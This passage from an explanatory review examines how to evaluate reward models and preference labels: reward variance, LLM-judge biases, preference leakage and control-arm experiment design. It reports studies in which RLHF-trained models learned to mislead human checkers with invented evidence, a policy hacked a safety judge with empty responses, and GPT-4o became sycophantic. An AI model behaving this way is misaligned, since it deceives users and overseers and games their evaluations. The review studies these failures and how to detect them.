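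That policy started at 53.9, and its whole gain came from three conversational benchmarks that language models grade. "Better policy" here therefore mostly means one whose conversation those judges prefer. On the other five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions, it scored slightly lower than before training.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

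Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out the consequences.

In the simplest case, a policy has one adjustable weight (a logit) for each possible response. A small training step changes the weight of response y in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\big]$$

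where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. If the responses that the policy usually writes all get nearly the same reward, every bracket that matters is close to zero and the policy barely moves. Reward variance measures this. It is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt.

In this invented example, two reward models both use the whole range from 0 to 1. The careful one orders every pair correctly, while the rough one reverses B and C.

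| | Policy's probability | True quality | Careful model's score | Rough model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Response B | 49% | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Response C | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| **Reward variance** | | | 0.010 | 0.248 |
| **Probability of A after one step** | | | 50.3% | 62.0% |
| **Average true quality after one step** | | | 0.746 | 0.805 |

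Average quality starts at 0.745, and a step of training with the perfectly accurate reward model barely raises it, while the same step with the less accurate model raises it much more. The accurate model's scores mainly separate C from the other responses, and the policy hardly ever writes C.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. They also prove that, for policies with one weight per response, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets nearly every pair wrong but scores one good response far above everything else.

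The researchers then trained Pythia 2.8B with six reward models, treating the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five were ordinary reward models that ordered 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly and had reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The researchers made the sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy.

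The negative figure is little cause for concern, because one of the six models was built to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues say that the sign depends on which reward models are compared. More surprisingly, some ordinary proxies were better training signals than ArmoRM's own scores for the first couple of passes. With longer training, the policies trained on proxies stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. High variance makes a policy learn faster, but what it learns may still be wrong. In a test with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every language model, but it was inaccurate, and true reward did not rise to match.

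This helps explain why accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling so much better than those of training. Best-of-n sampling only needs the best response to score highest, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, whatever the gaps between its scores. Reward variance may also explain why mismatched reward models led to poor training in Malik and colleagues' runs. The variance depends on the policy's responses, and a reward model that separates one policy's responses well can give another's nearly equal scores. Malik and colleagues' published scores don't include variances, so they can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

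### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy also treats every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) uses the same update rule to classify errors by their effect on training.

The familiar harmful error is a high score for a bad response, which the policy then learns to produce. A middling score for a bad response can also do harm if the policy already produces that response often, because the policy may keep producing it for a very long time before improving.

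Errors are usually benign when the wrong score is still below the policy's average reward. The bracket in the update rule is then negative, so the response tends to lose probability whether its score is slightly too low or far too low. Errors on responses that the policy almost never produces are also benign, at least for a while. Shang and colleagues prove this only for responses whose starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. Their proof is therefore consistent with Wahi's five-output example, where strong optimization made two rare, overrated outputs the most common ones.

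An error can even be beneficial if it gives a low score to a mediocre response. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the policy starts by writing the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. Its average reward is −0.62, and the pushes on the two responses are

$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.62) = 0.016 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.20 \times (0.8 + 0.62) = 0.284$$

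The mediocre response gets almost 18 times the push that the best response gets, although its reward is lower. Once it makes up nearly all of the policy's output, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best response is then only 0.2 above average and very rare, so training nearly stops. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the best response is the only one above average, and the policy moves straight towards it.

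Shang and colleagues saw something similar in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained on prompts that each came with two extra instructions. When the model got half the reward for following only one instruction, and one was much easier than the other at the start, it sometimes learned only the easy one. Rewarding it only for following both could get it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy at first, either scheme tended to work.

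Harm-aware accuracy uses this way of sorting errors to test reward models. It doesn't count a wrongly ordered pair as an error if the rejected response still scores below the policy's average reward. The researchers trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as true quality, and compared how the reward models ranked by accuracy and by gain in true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the top reward model by it usually lost less of the available gain. But its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to pairs that the policy was unlikely to write didn't consistently help.

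The theory identifies real ways in which accuracy misleads, but correcting for them leaves most of the variation between reward models unexplained. Shang and colleagues make the same point and suggest that adjusting accuracy may not be enough.

### Small samples and home-made benchmarks

These studies compare few reward models, because each one requires at least one training run and often several. Ivison and colleagues had four, Razin and colleagues had six in their main experiment, and Lai and colleagues apparently had seven. The range of accuracy is often narrow as well. Lai and colleagues' reward models all had label accuracies between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3. A correlation over three percentage points is weak evidence about whether going from 60% to 75% would help.

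In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and tested them on tasks about particular cultures. Scores on their own benchmark, CARB, explained more than 60% of the variation in policy quality (a correlation above 0.77), while scores on M-RewardBench, a rival benchmark, explained less than 10%.

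That is a strong result for this literature, and it comes from reinforcement learning, where other benchmarks do badly. The reward models also had various base models, so a mismatch with the policy evidently doesn't always destroy the link. But M-RewardBench is a translated test of general ability, and a test of cultural knowledge should predict performance on cultural tasks better than it does.

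Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, likewise report that their benchmark predicts policy quality better than earlier ones, in both best-of-n sampling and PPO. Its preferred responses follow criteria specific to one user, and its rejected responses ignore them. The researchers score the policies on the same kind of personal criteria, which gives the benchmark a built-in advantage over any test that measures something else. Lai and colleagues also devised their own measure, the fidelity score, as did Shang and colleagues with harm-aware accuracy.

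This doesn't make the results wrong. A test that resembles the task probably does predict performance on it better, which is useful to know. But whether a benchmark correlates with policy quality depends on the policy tasks its makers chose, as Malik and colleagues acknowledge when they compare benchmarks. On their nine sound, matched reward models, four other benchmarks had correlations with policy quality between −0.44 and 0.12, so none of them would have helped much either.

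The measure of policy quality used in these correlations can also be unreliable. Wen et al., Razin et al. and Shang et al. all used a reward model's score in their main experiments, and that score may share errors with the reward models being compared.

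## When the measure of quality is itself a proxy

Most of the experiments so far used a win rate to check whether higher preference accuracy meant better writing. But a win rate only counts a judge's preferences, and any judge can prefer the worse response, whether it is another language model, a paid rater or a user of the finished product.

### Position and length

A language model's verdict on two responses can depend on which one comes first. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges on MT-Bench, a public set of comparisons with verdicts from human experts, and showed them each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2. Qwen still gave almost identical verdicts when it was given the same pairs again, so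 repeating a test doesn't reveal this bias.

Position bias is fairly easy to deal with. Putting each model's response first half the time stops the bias from favouring either model, although it still pulls the win rate towards 50%. The bias also seems to be fading. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that language-model judges from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the responses swapped places. Cheaper judges may bring back this and other biases, though. They also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and cost 37 times less. All eight changed verdicts after a swap, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

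Swapping the order of the responses doesn't cancel out length bias, because the longer responses may all come from the same model. This bias became a well-known problem on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary responses rose from 50% to 64.3% when it was asked to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise.

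Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both responses had been the same length. It starts by predicting the judge's verdicts with a regression:

$$P(\text{judge prefers the model}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is how much longer its response is, s is the standard deviation of these length differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long response even longer adds little. The last term allows for some prompts being harder than others: γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x, and ψ is how much difficulty affects this model compared with the baseline. The calculation then has three steps:

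1. Estimate the difficulty of each prompt from the results of all the models on the leaderboard.
2. For each model separately, find the θ, φ and ψ that best predict the judge's verdicts.
3. Set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 prompts. The result is the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the model's responses are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, so, ignoring difficulty, the judge prefers the model σ(−0.4 + 0.61) = σ(0.21) = 55% of the time. Without the length term, the judge would prefer it σ(−0.4) = 40% of the time, so the model beats the baseline only because its responses are longer.

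With the correction, the baseline's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when it was asked for more or less detail. The benchmark's ranking of 38 models also came closer to the ranking on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where users vote between responses from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though an improvement of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

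If a longer response is better because it contains more useful information, the correction can count some of that quality as length bias. Developers can also exploit the correction. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses down to a few characters and left only the strongest intact, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. They added a penalty on the length term to counter this, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%. The correction also doesn't remove all of the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length still moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

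Length control can even affect which preference labels look better. Geng and colleagues found that a model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored surprisingly low on AlpacaEval 2. They think length control was the likely reason, since this model's responses were about 200 characters longer than those of the model trained on labels based on model size.

It is unclear how much length still sways current judges. Norman and colleagues report a correlation below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 judges they tested. This is suspiciously low, since longer responses are often more complete and even a fair judge should pick them somewhat more often. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the bias more directly by padding responses with filler. Three of the five judges, including Llama, favoured the padded version, Claude favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Two judges can therefore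 disagree about which of two models is better simply because one writes more.

### How often judges agree with people

The judges that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with the human experts on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs. Some agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the judge and the experts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judges' kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51, and the researchers conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell responses apart.

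That conclusion is probably too harsh. With two equally common verdicts, chance agreement (p_e) is 0.5, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The published kappa for a judge with 85% agreement is 0.51, probably because the agreement figures leave out pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. If so, much of the shortfall comes from the judge failing to recognize ties rather than picking the wrong response.

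Agreement also depends on the judge's task. It is high for factual answers with clear criteria, as in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), and for finding violations of a written rubric, as in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026). It is lower when the judge must choose the more persuasive of two arguments, as in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), or the better of two research ideas, as in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026).

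| Task | Agreement between two people | Between judge and people | Between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers (*Blind Men and the Elephant*) | – | 90–93% | – |
| Breaches of a rubric (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 89% | 87% | – |
| Persuasiveness (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56% | 72% (majority vote) | – |
| Research ideas (*Distill, Debate, Discover*) | 44% | 64–65% | 82% |

On persuasiveness, the judge seems to agree with people better than they agree with each other, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a majority vote is less noisy than a single opinion. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) points this out about its own results. If every rater independently picks the better response 75% of the time, two raters agree 62.5% of the time, while an equally accurate judge agrees with the majority of three raters 67% of the time.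 This difference in noise can't explain the whole gap on persuasiveness. If raters agree with each other 56% of the time, a judge just like them would match the majority at most 67% of the time, however many people vote.

On research ideas, the two judges agreed with each other far more than with people. Many of their disagreements with people involved ties, and directly opposed verdicts were rare. Still, judges that resemble each other are likely to share mistakes, which limits the value of asking several of them. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot responses, a majority vote of eight judges did worse than a single small judge trained on human preferences. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking alone matched the experts' majority preference 75% of the time, compared with 69% for a vote of three judges. Shared mistakes also weaken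 the checks on a gold reward that use judges from other model families.

A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people do the rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two groups. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers weren't rating at random, because their average scores were reliable. The experts' scores predicted those averages no better than the judge's did, so the two groups were evidently looking for different things.

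A judge can also match human scores poorly even when the human raters agree with one another. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people scored legal reasoning within one point of each other 87% to 91% of the time, yet each LLM judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the human average. The judges still agreed on how to rank the three setups. A judge that is unreliable on single responses can still rank models well because random errors average out over many prompts, but a shared bias does not.

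### When the judge also labelled the training data

The language models that write preference labels often serve as judges too. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this overlap. They trained one "student" model on data from GPT-4o and another on data from Gemini 1.5, then had both larger models judge both students. For each student, they took the win rate given by the judge that supplied its training data and calculated the percentage by which it exceeded the average of both judges' win rates for that student. Their leakage score is the average of the two percentages.

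The leakage score was 23.6% for students that imitated the judges' responses and 5.2% for students trained with DPO on the judges' labels. For a student with an average win rate of 50%, a score of 5.2% means a win rate of 52.6% under its own judge and 47.4% under the other. That five-point gap is large enough to change which of two similar models looks better. The 5.2% figure is a rough estimate, though, because the DPO test covered only one pair of judges. With imitation, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage.

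The judges were poor at recognizing their own students' responses, but a small classifier identified which student wrote a response 82% of the time. For GPT and Gemini, rewriting the responses to remove stylistic habits cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. So the students seem to pick up a style that the judge scores higher without identifying its source. Judges are also biased towards their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than the other judges ranked them.

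A weak judge that both labels the training pairs and scores the trained model can give almost any output a high score. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models with online DPO, which collects new pairs from the model as it trains. The same judge labelled those pairs and measured the trained model's win rate against the starting model. One run trained Gemma 2B to be harmless, with Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety, as the judge.

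| Training step | Average response length (characters) | Empty responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | – |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | – |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | – |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | above 70% |

By the end, the model was producing only empty responses, yet it won more than 70% of comparisons against its earlier version. An empty response is harmless, which may be why a safety model scored it highly.

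Other runs show how this could mislead someone comparing training signals. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on randomly selected pairs labelled by an old, weak reward model based on DeBERTa, it reached a win rate of 97.9%, but its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 5.3 points. With Skywork, a much stronger reward model, the win rate was only 60.9%, but benchmark accuracy rose by 1.2 points. An experimenter who used each reward model to evaluate the model trained on its labels would have chosen DeBERTa. The win rate here has the same weakness as preference accuracy, because it mostly measures how well the model has learned the labeller's preferences.

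### What human raters notice

Human raters avoid some of these problems, but their judgments aren't a fixed standard either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped raters' choices, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Collecting more ratings would fix random mistakes, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found in two datasets that inconsistency leaned in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. Readers often can't check how serious the problem is in a given dataset. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review that found no figures for agreement between raters in most of the major RLHF papers.

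Lukassen and colleagues review earlier research which found that fake references and rich formatting influenced both people and machines. The larger worry is that preference training might teach a model to look right to the people who check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on programming problems and questions about long stories, both with known answers.

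They trained models with about 7 billion parameters using reinforcement learning. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained to imitate human ratings of similar answers and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Before and after training, 35 experienced readers judged the model's story answers, with the story in front of them and three minutes for each answer, and 10 students judged its programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table gives the rise in how often they approved the model's answers and in how often they approved wrong ones.

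| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct. The trained models invented evidence about the stories that readers found convincing, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the students' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the answers became more correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

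In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code. During training, the model received only the first few hundred tokens of each story, although the stories average about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, that excerpt didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, which truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

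Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering and gave both models the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, instead of staying flat. Without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that missing information was the main reason the original models didn't improve. They didn't repeat the part with human raters or retrain on the other two setups.

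In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defends the setup as realistic because people with limited time can't check long documents either. That is a fair reason to hide the story from the reward model, but not from the model that has to answer, which had little chance of becoming more correct without it, however good the reward was.

The human results still stand. Raters who had the story, and who earned more for being right, approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. The replication casts doubt on how often ordinary preference training produces models that have this effect. A rise in approval is therefore weak evidence of improvement when the people or models that supplied the training signal couldn't check the answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a top satisfaction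 rating to more than 80% but also made misleading language more common.

One can reasonably reply that preference is part of quality. There is no answer key for a wedding toast or a friendly explanation of a tax form. If most readers prefer one model's version, it is better in the sense that matters, and calling their taste a "bias" only replaces it with the researcher's. A liking for detail or clear headings may also be sensible. This argument works well when readers can judge a response by reading it, as with the haiku in Prolific's study, but badly when the response makes claims they can't check or has effects that appear only later.

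### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both of those limits matter for a product that people use for advice. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

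OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

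Before launch, the automated test results looked fine, and people seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares it with the old one. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related issues. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

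The A/B test should have been the strongest evidence available because it had a control group, which most evidence from deployed systems lacks. It didn't help because it mainly measured whether users liked the model, and the thumbs-up signal had trained the model to be liked. The training signal and the quality measure overlapped in the same way in Oh and colleagues' runs, with a reward model in place of users. OpenAI's first explanation, which users reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

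OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests. It also said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a launch even if the A/B results were good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and release some updates to volunteers first.

OpenAI says it learned from the case how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had not been a primary focus. Laboratory studies can't easily provide this kind of evidence. A benchmark of prompts written in advance would probably have contained few such conversations, and bad advice would have had no real consequences.

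The case is much weaker evidence of what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment. It hasn't published the A/B test data or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

In the same month, Meta's Llama 4 showed how far a model can climb a ranking when its developer aims for votes. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental came second on LMArena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released a different version to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental model was customized "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its rules.

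LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle* (2025) reports that the experimental model's responses were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The public version ranked below months-old rivals when LMArena tested it, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which combines scores from many benchmarks, places the public model 15th of 101 at its release.

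This also matters for length control, because Dubois and colleagues used votes from the same website as their standard. If voters reward length and formatting, a benchmark can match their votes more closely without getting closer to what a careful reader would choose. But it's unclear from the published comparisons how much the style contributed. Meta may have changed other things in the experimental version, and nobody outside the company can retrain it without the emoticons and collect new votes.

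## How to design an evaluation that separates the two

A team with its own small model can change the labels on a fixed set of preference pairs and retrain the model to measure the effect. Outsiders couldn't retrain Llama 4 to find out how many votes its emoticons gained. The experiment described here uses 25 training runs to test one suspect set of labels. Prolific trained its 360-million-parameter model in about an hour, and at that rate the runs would take about a day.

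### Five sets of labels

Every run starts from the same model and uses the same prompts, with the same two responses to each. The five groups of runs, or arms, differ only in which response is labeled "chosen".

| Arm | Labels | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Majority choice of several careful raters | This experiment couldn't have detected an improvement |
| Suspect | The labels under test | – |
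| Shuffled | The suspect labels, reassigned to pairs at random | Any further training on these responses would have helped |
| Reversed | The suspect labels, all swapped | Any consistent set of labels would have helped |
| Surface | The longer response always wins, or a similar rule | The suspect labels teach only that feature |

If training on the best labels doesn't improve the model either, then the lack of improvement from the suspect labels is no evidence that they are bad. The learning rate may be wrong, or both responses in most pairs may be worse than what the model already writes.

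A model that improves when trained on shuffled labels has gained from the training itself, as some Qwen models did with random rewards. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a similar case with agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulation. Training them to predict what they would observe next seemed to help, but training them on shuffled or meaningless targets helped at least as much. With one random seed, the agents' success rate averaged 78.8% with the meaningless targets and was 68.6% with the real ones. With another seed, the figures were 67.9% and 57.9%.

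A shuffled-label control should use the same response pairs as the main run, so that only the labels differ. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), the main DPO run used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, while the random control used two correct responses picked and ordered at random, so the runs differed in their text as well as their labels. Shuffling also changes nothing if the chosen response always comes first in the file, because every label is then "first". The team should put the responses in random order before shuffling the labels, and use a new shuffle for each run.

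An evaluation can include a second model trained with the suspect labels reversed, since reversed labels are just as consistent. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) trained in both directions in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* to confirm that the labels caused the change they saw, rather than some side effect of training. A judge model instructed to love cats chose between strings of numbers, and a student model learned from its choices with DPO. Relative to a control, the student's preference for cats rose by 5.47 on the researchers' scale with the judge's labels and fell by 7.87 with the labels reversed.

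Using the reversed arm also requires fewer comparisons. If reversing the labels reverses their effect, the gap between the suspect and reversed arms is twice the gap between the suspect and shuffled arms, so detecting it takes a quarter as many comparisons.

Length is the obvious candidate for the surface arm. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), reinforcement learning with length as the only reward reproduced most of the gains in simulated preference from learned reward models. Errors that follow length can also do more damage than random ones. When *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested DPO with 10% of labels flipped, preference accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.3% if the flips were random, and to 51.7% if they depended on length. Still, the team should compare length with other features (bullet points, bold text, emojis) before settling on it. It can count how often choosing by each feature gives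 the same response as the suspect labels, and use the feature with the highest agreement.

All the arms need the same learning rate, beta and starting checkpoint. Tuning these settings for only one arm gives it an advantage unrelated to its labels.

### What to measure

The team should measure each model's preference accuracy twice on held-out pairs, once against labels produced the same way as its training labels and once against trusted labels. Suppose the suspect labels match the trusted ones on 70% of pairs. A model that has learned the suspect labels perfectly scores 70% on the trusted ones, one that has learned the reversed labels perfectly scores 30%, and one trained on shuffled labels scores about 50%.

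The software also computes the raw log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so recording them takes almost no extra work. If a model's writing gets worse, the team should check whether both log-probabilities have fallen.

Win rates should come from fresh prompts and a judge that had no part in the labelling. Li and colleagues count a judge as related to the model that produced the training data if they are the same model, if one descends from the other or learned from its output, or if they belong to the same family. In their fine-tuning tests, the smallest student models got the largest unfair advantage from a related judge, which is a particular concern for a small experiment.

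*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* shows how hard it is to interpret results without an independent judge. GPT-4o both rated the training responses and judged the result. Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, but the gain was only 62% as large when a larger Llama model rated the responses instead. GPT-4o may give better ratings, or it may favour a model trained on its own ratings. The paper acknowledges this overlap and that every result comes from a single run.

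An evaluation should account for response length even when the judge is independent. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measured the effect of DPO on the 7B version of TÜLU 2, an open model. DPO raised the win rate by 4.73 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 3.20 points when the judge compared responses of similar length.

Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and code with tests, are the only measure here that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. They cover only part of what users want, so a model's win rate can rise without its scores on these tasks improving. Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 970 questions under plausible assumptions. A team with fewer questions can sample several answers to each. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling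 ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Equal KL divergence and a stopping rule

The team should compare the arms at equal KL divergence from the reference model, because good labels can move a model further than bad ones in the same number of steps. To estimate the KL divergence, the team samples responses from the trained model, subtracts each response's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the trained model, and averages the differences. For example, a response with log-probabilities of −90 under the trained model and −100 under the reference model has a difference of 10. The team saves checkpoints often and compares the arms at levels set beforehand, such as 5, 10 and 20. If the shuffled arm never reaches the highest level, the comparison with it has to stop at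 a lower one. It also helps to record KL divergence per token, because longer responses accumulate more of it.

Someone who can stop a run at any moment can make almost any arm look good. Ye and Benton had their expert model score about 100 new responses every 50 steps, and treated a fall of more than one standard deviation as a sign of over-optimization. Over-optimization began at different points in different runs, so a step count that suits one run may not suit the next. But small checks are noisy. A win rate from 100 comparisons has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Even if the true win rate were constant, stopping at the first decline would end about half of all runs at the second check.

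Training every run past the highest KL level and reporting the results at every level is safer. If the team also wants the best checkpoint from each run, it should choose that checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure it on another, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. The team should write down the KL levels, the main comparisons and the predicted results before training starts. Wang went further and published cryptographic fingerprints of some predictions before the runs finished, so that readers could check that nobody had changed those predictions.

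### How many comparisons

Suppose a trained model's true win rate over the starting model is 55%. To have an 80% chance of telling this from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team needs

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}\right)^2}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 780$$

independent comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A true win rate of 60% would take only about 200 comparisons, and 52% would take about 4,900. Prolific had about 150 ratings for each pair of models.

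Preference accuracy has the same problem. Prolific's two best recipes had accuracies of 0.628 and 0.648. If those figures came from 1,000 test pairs each, the standard error of their difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.628 \times 0.372}{1000} + \frac{0.648 \times 0.352}{1000}} = 0.0215$$

The gap of 0.020 is less than one standard error. But this formula treats the two results as independent, and they aren't if both models face the same pairs. Most pairs are easy for both models or hard for both, and only the pairs on which they differ affect the gap. If one model alone is right on b pairs and the other alone is right on c, the standard error is

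$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the models differ on 100 of the 1,000 pairs, split 60 to 40, the paired standard error is 0.010, so the gap of 2 percentage points is two standard errors wide and borderline significant. If they differ on 200 pairs, split 110 to 90, the same gap is only 1.4 standard errors wide. Miller calls the noise reduction from pairing "free" because it needs only the results for each question, not new data.

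Extra ratings of the same two responses add less information than ratings of new ones. With m ratings per prompt, the effective sample is the number of ratings divided by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same pair. If two raters agree 75% of the time and each response wins equally often overall, ρ is 0.5. Three ratings per prompt then give a divisor of 2, so 780 ratings spread over 260 prompts count as 390. The chance of detecting a 55% win rate falls from 80% to about 50%. For measuring a win rate, one rating on each of 780 prompts is a better use of the money.

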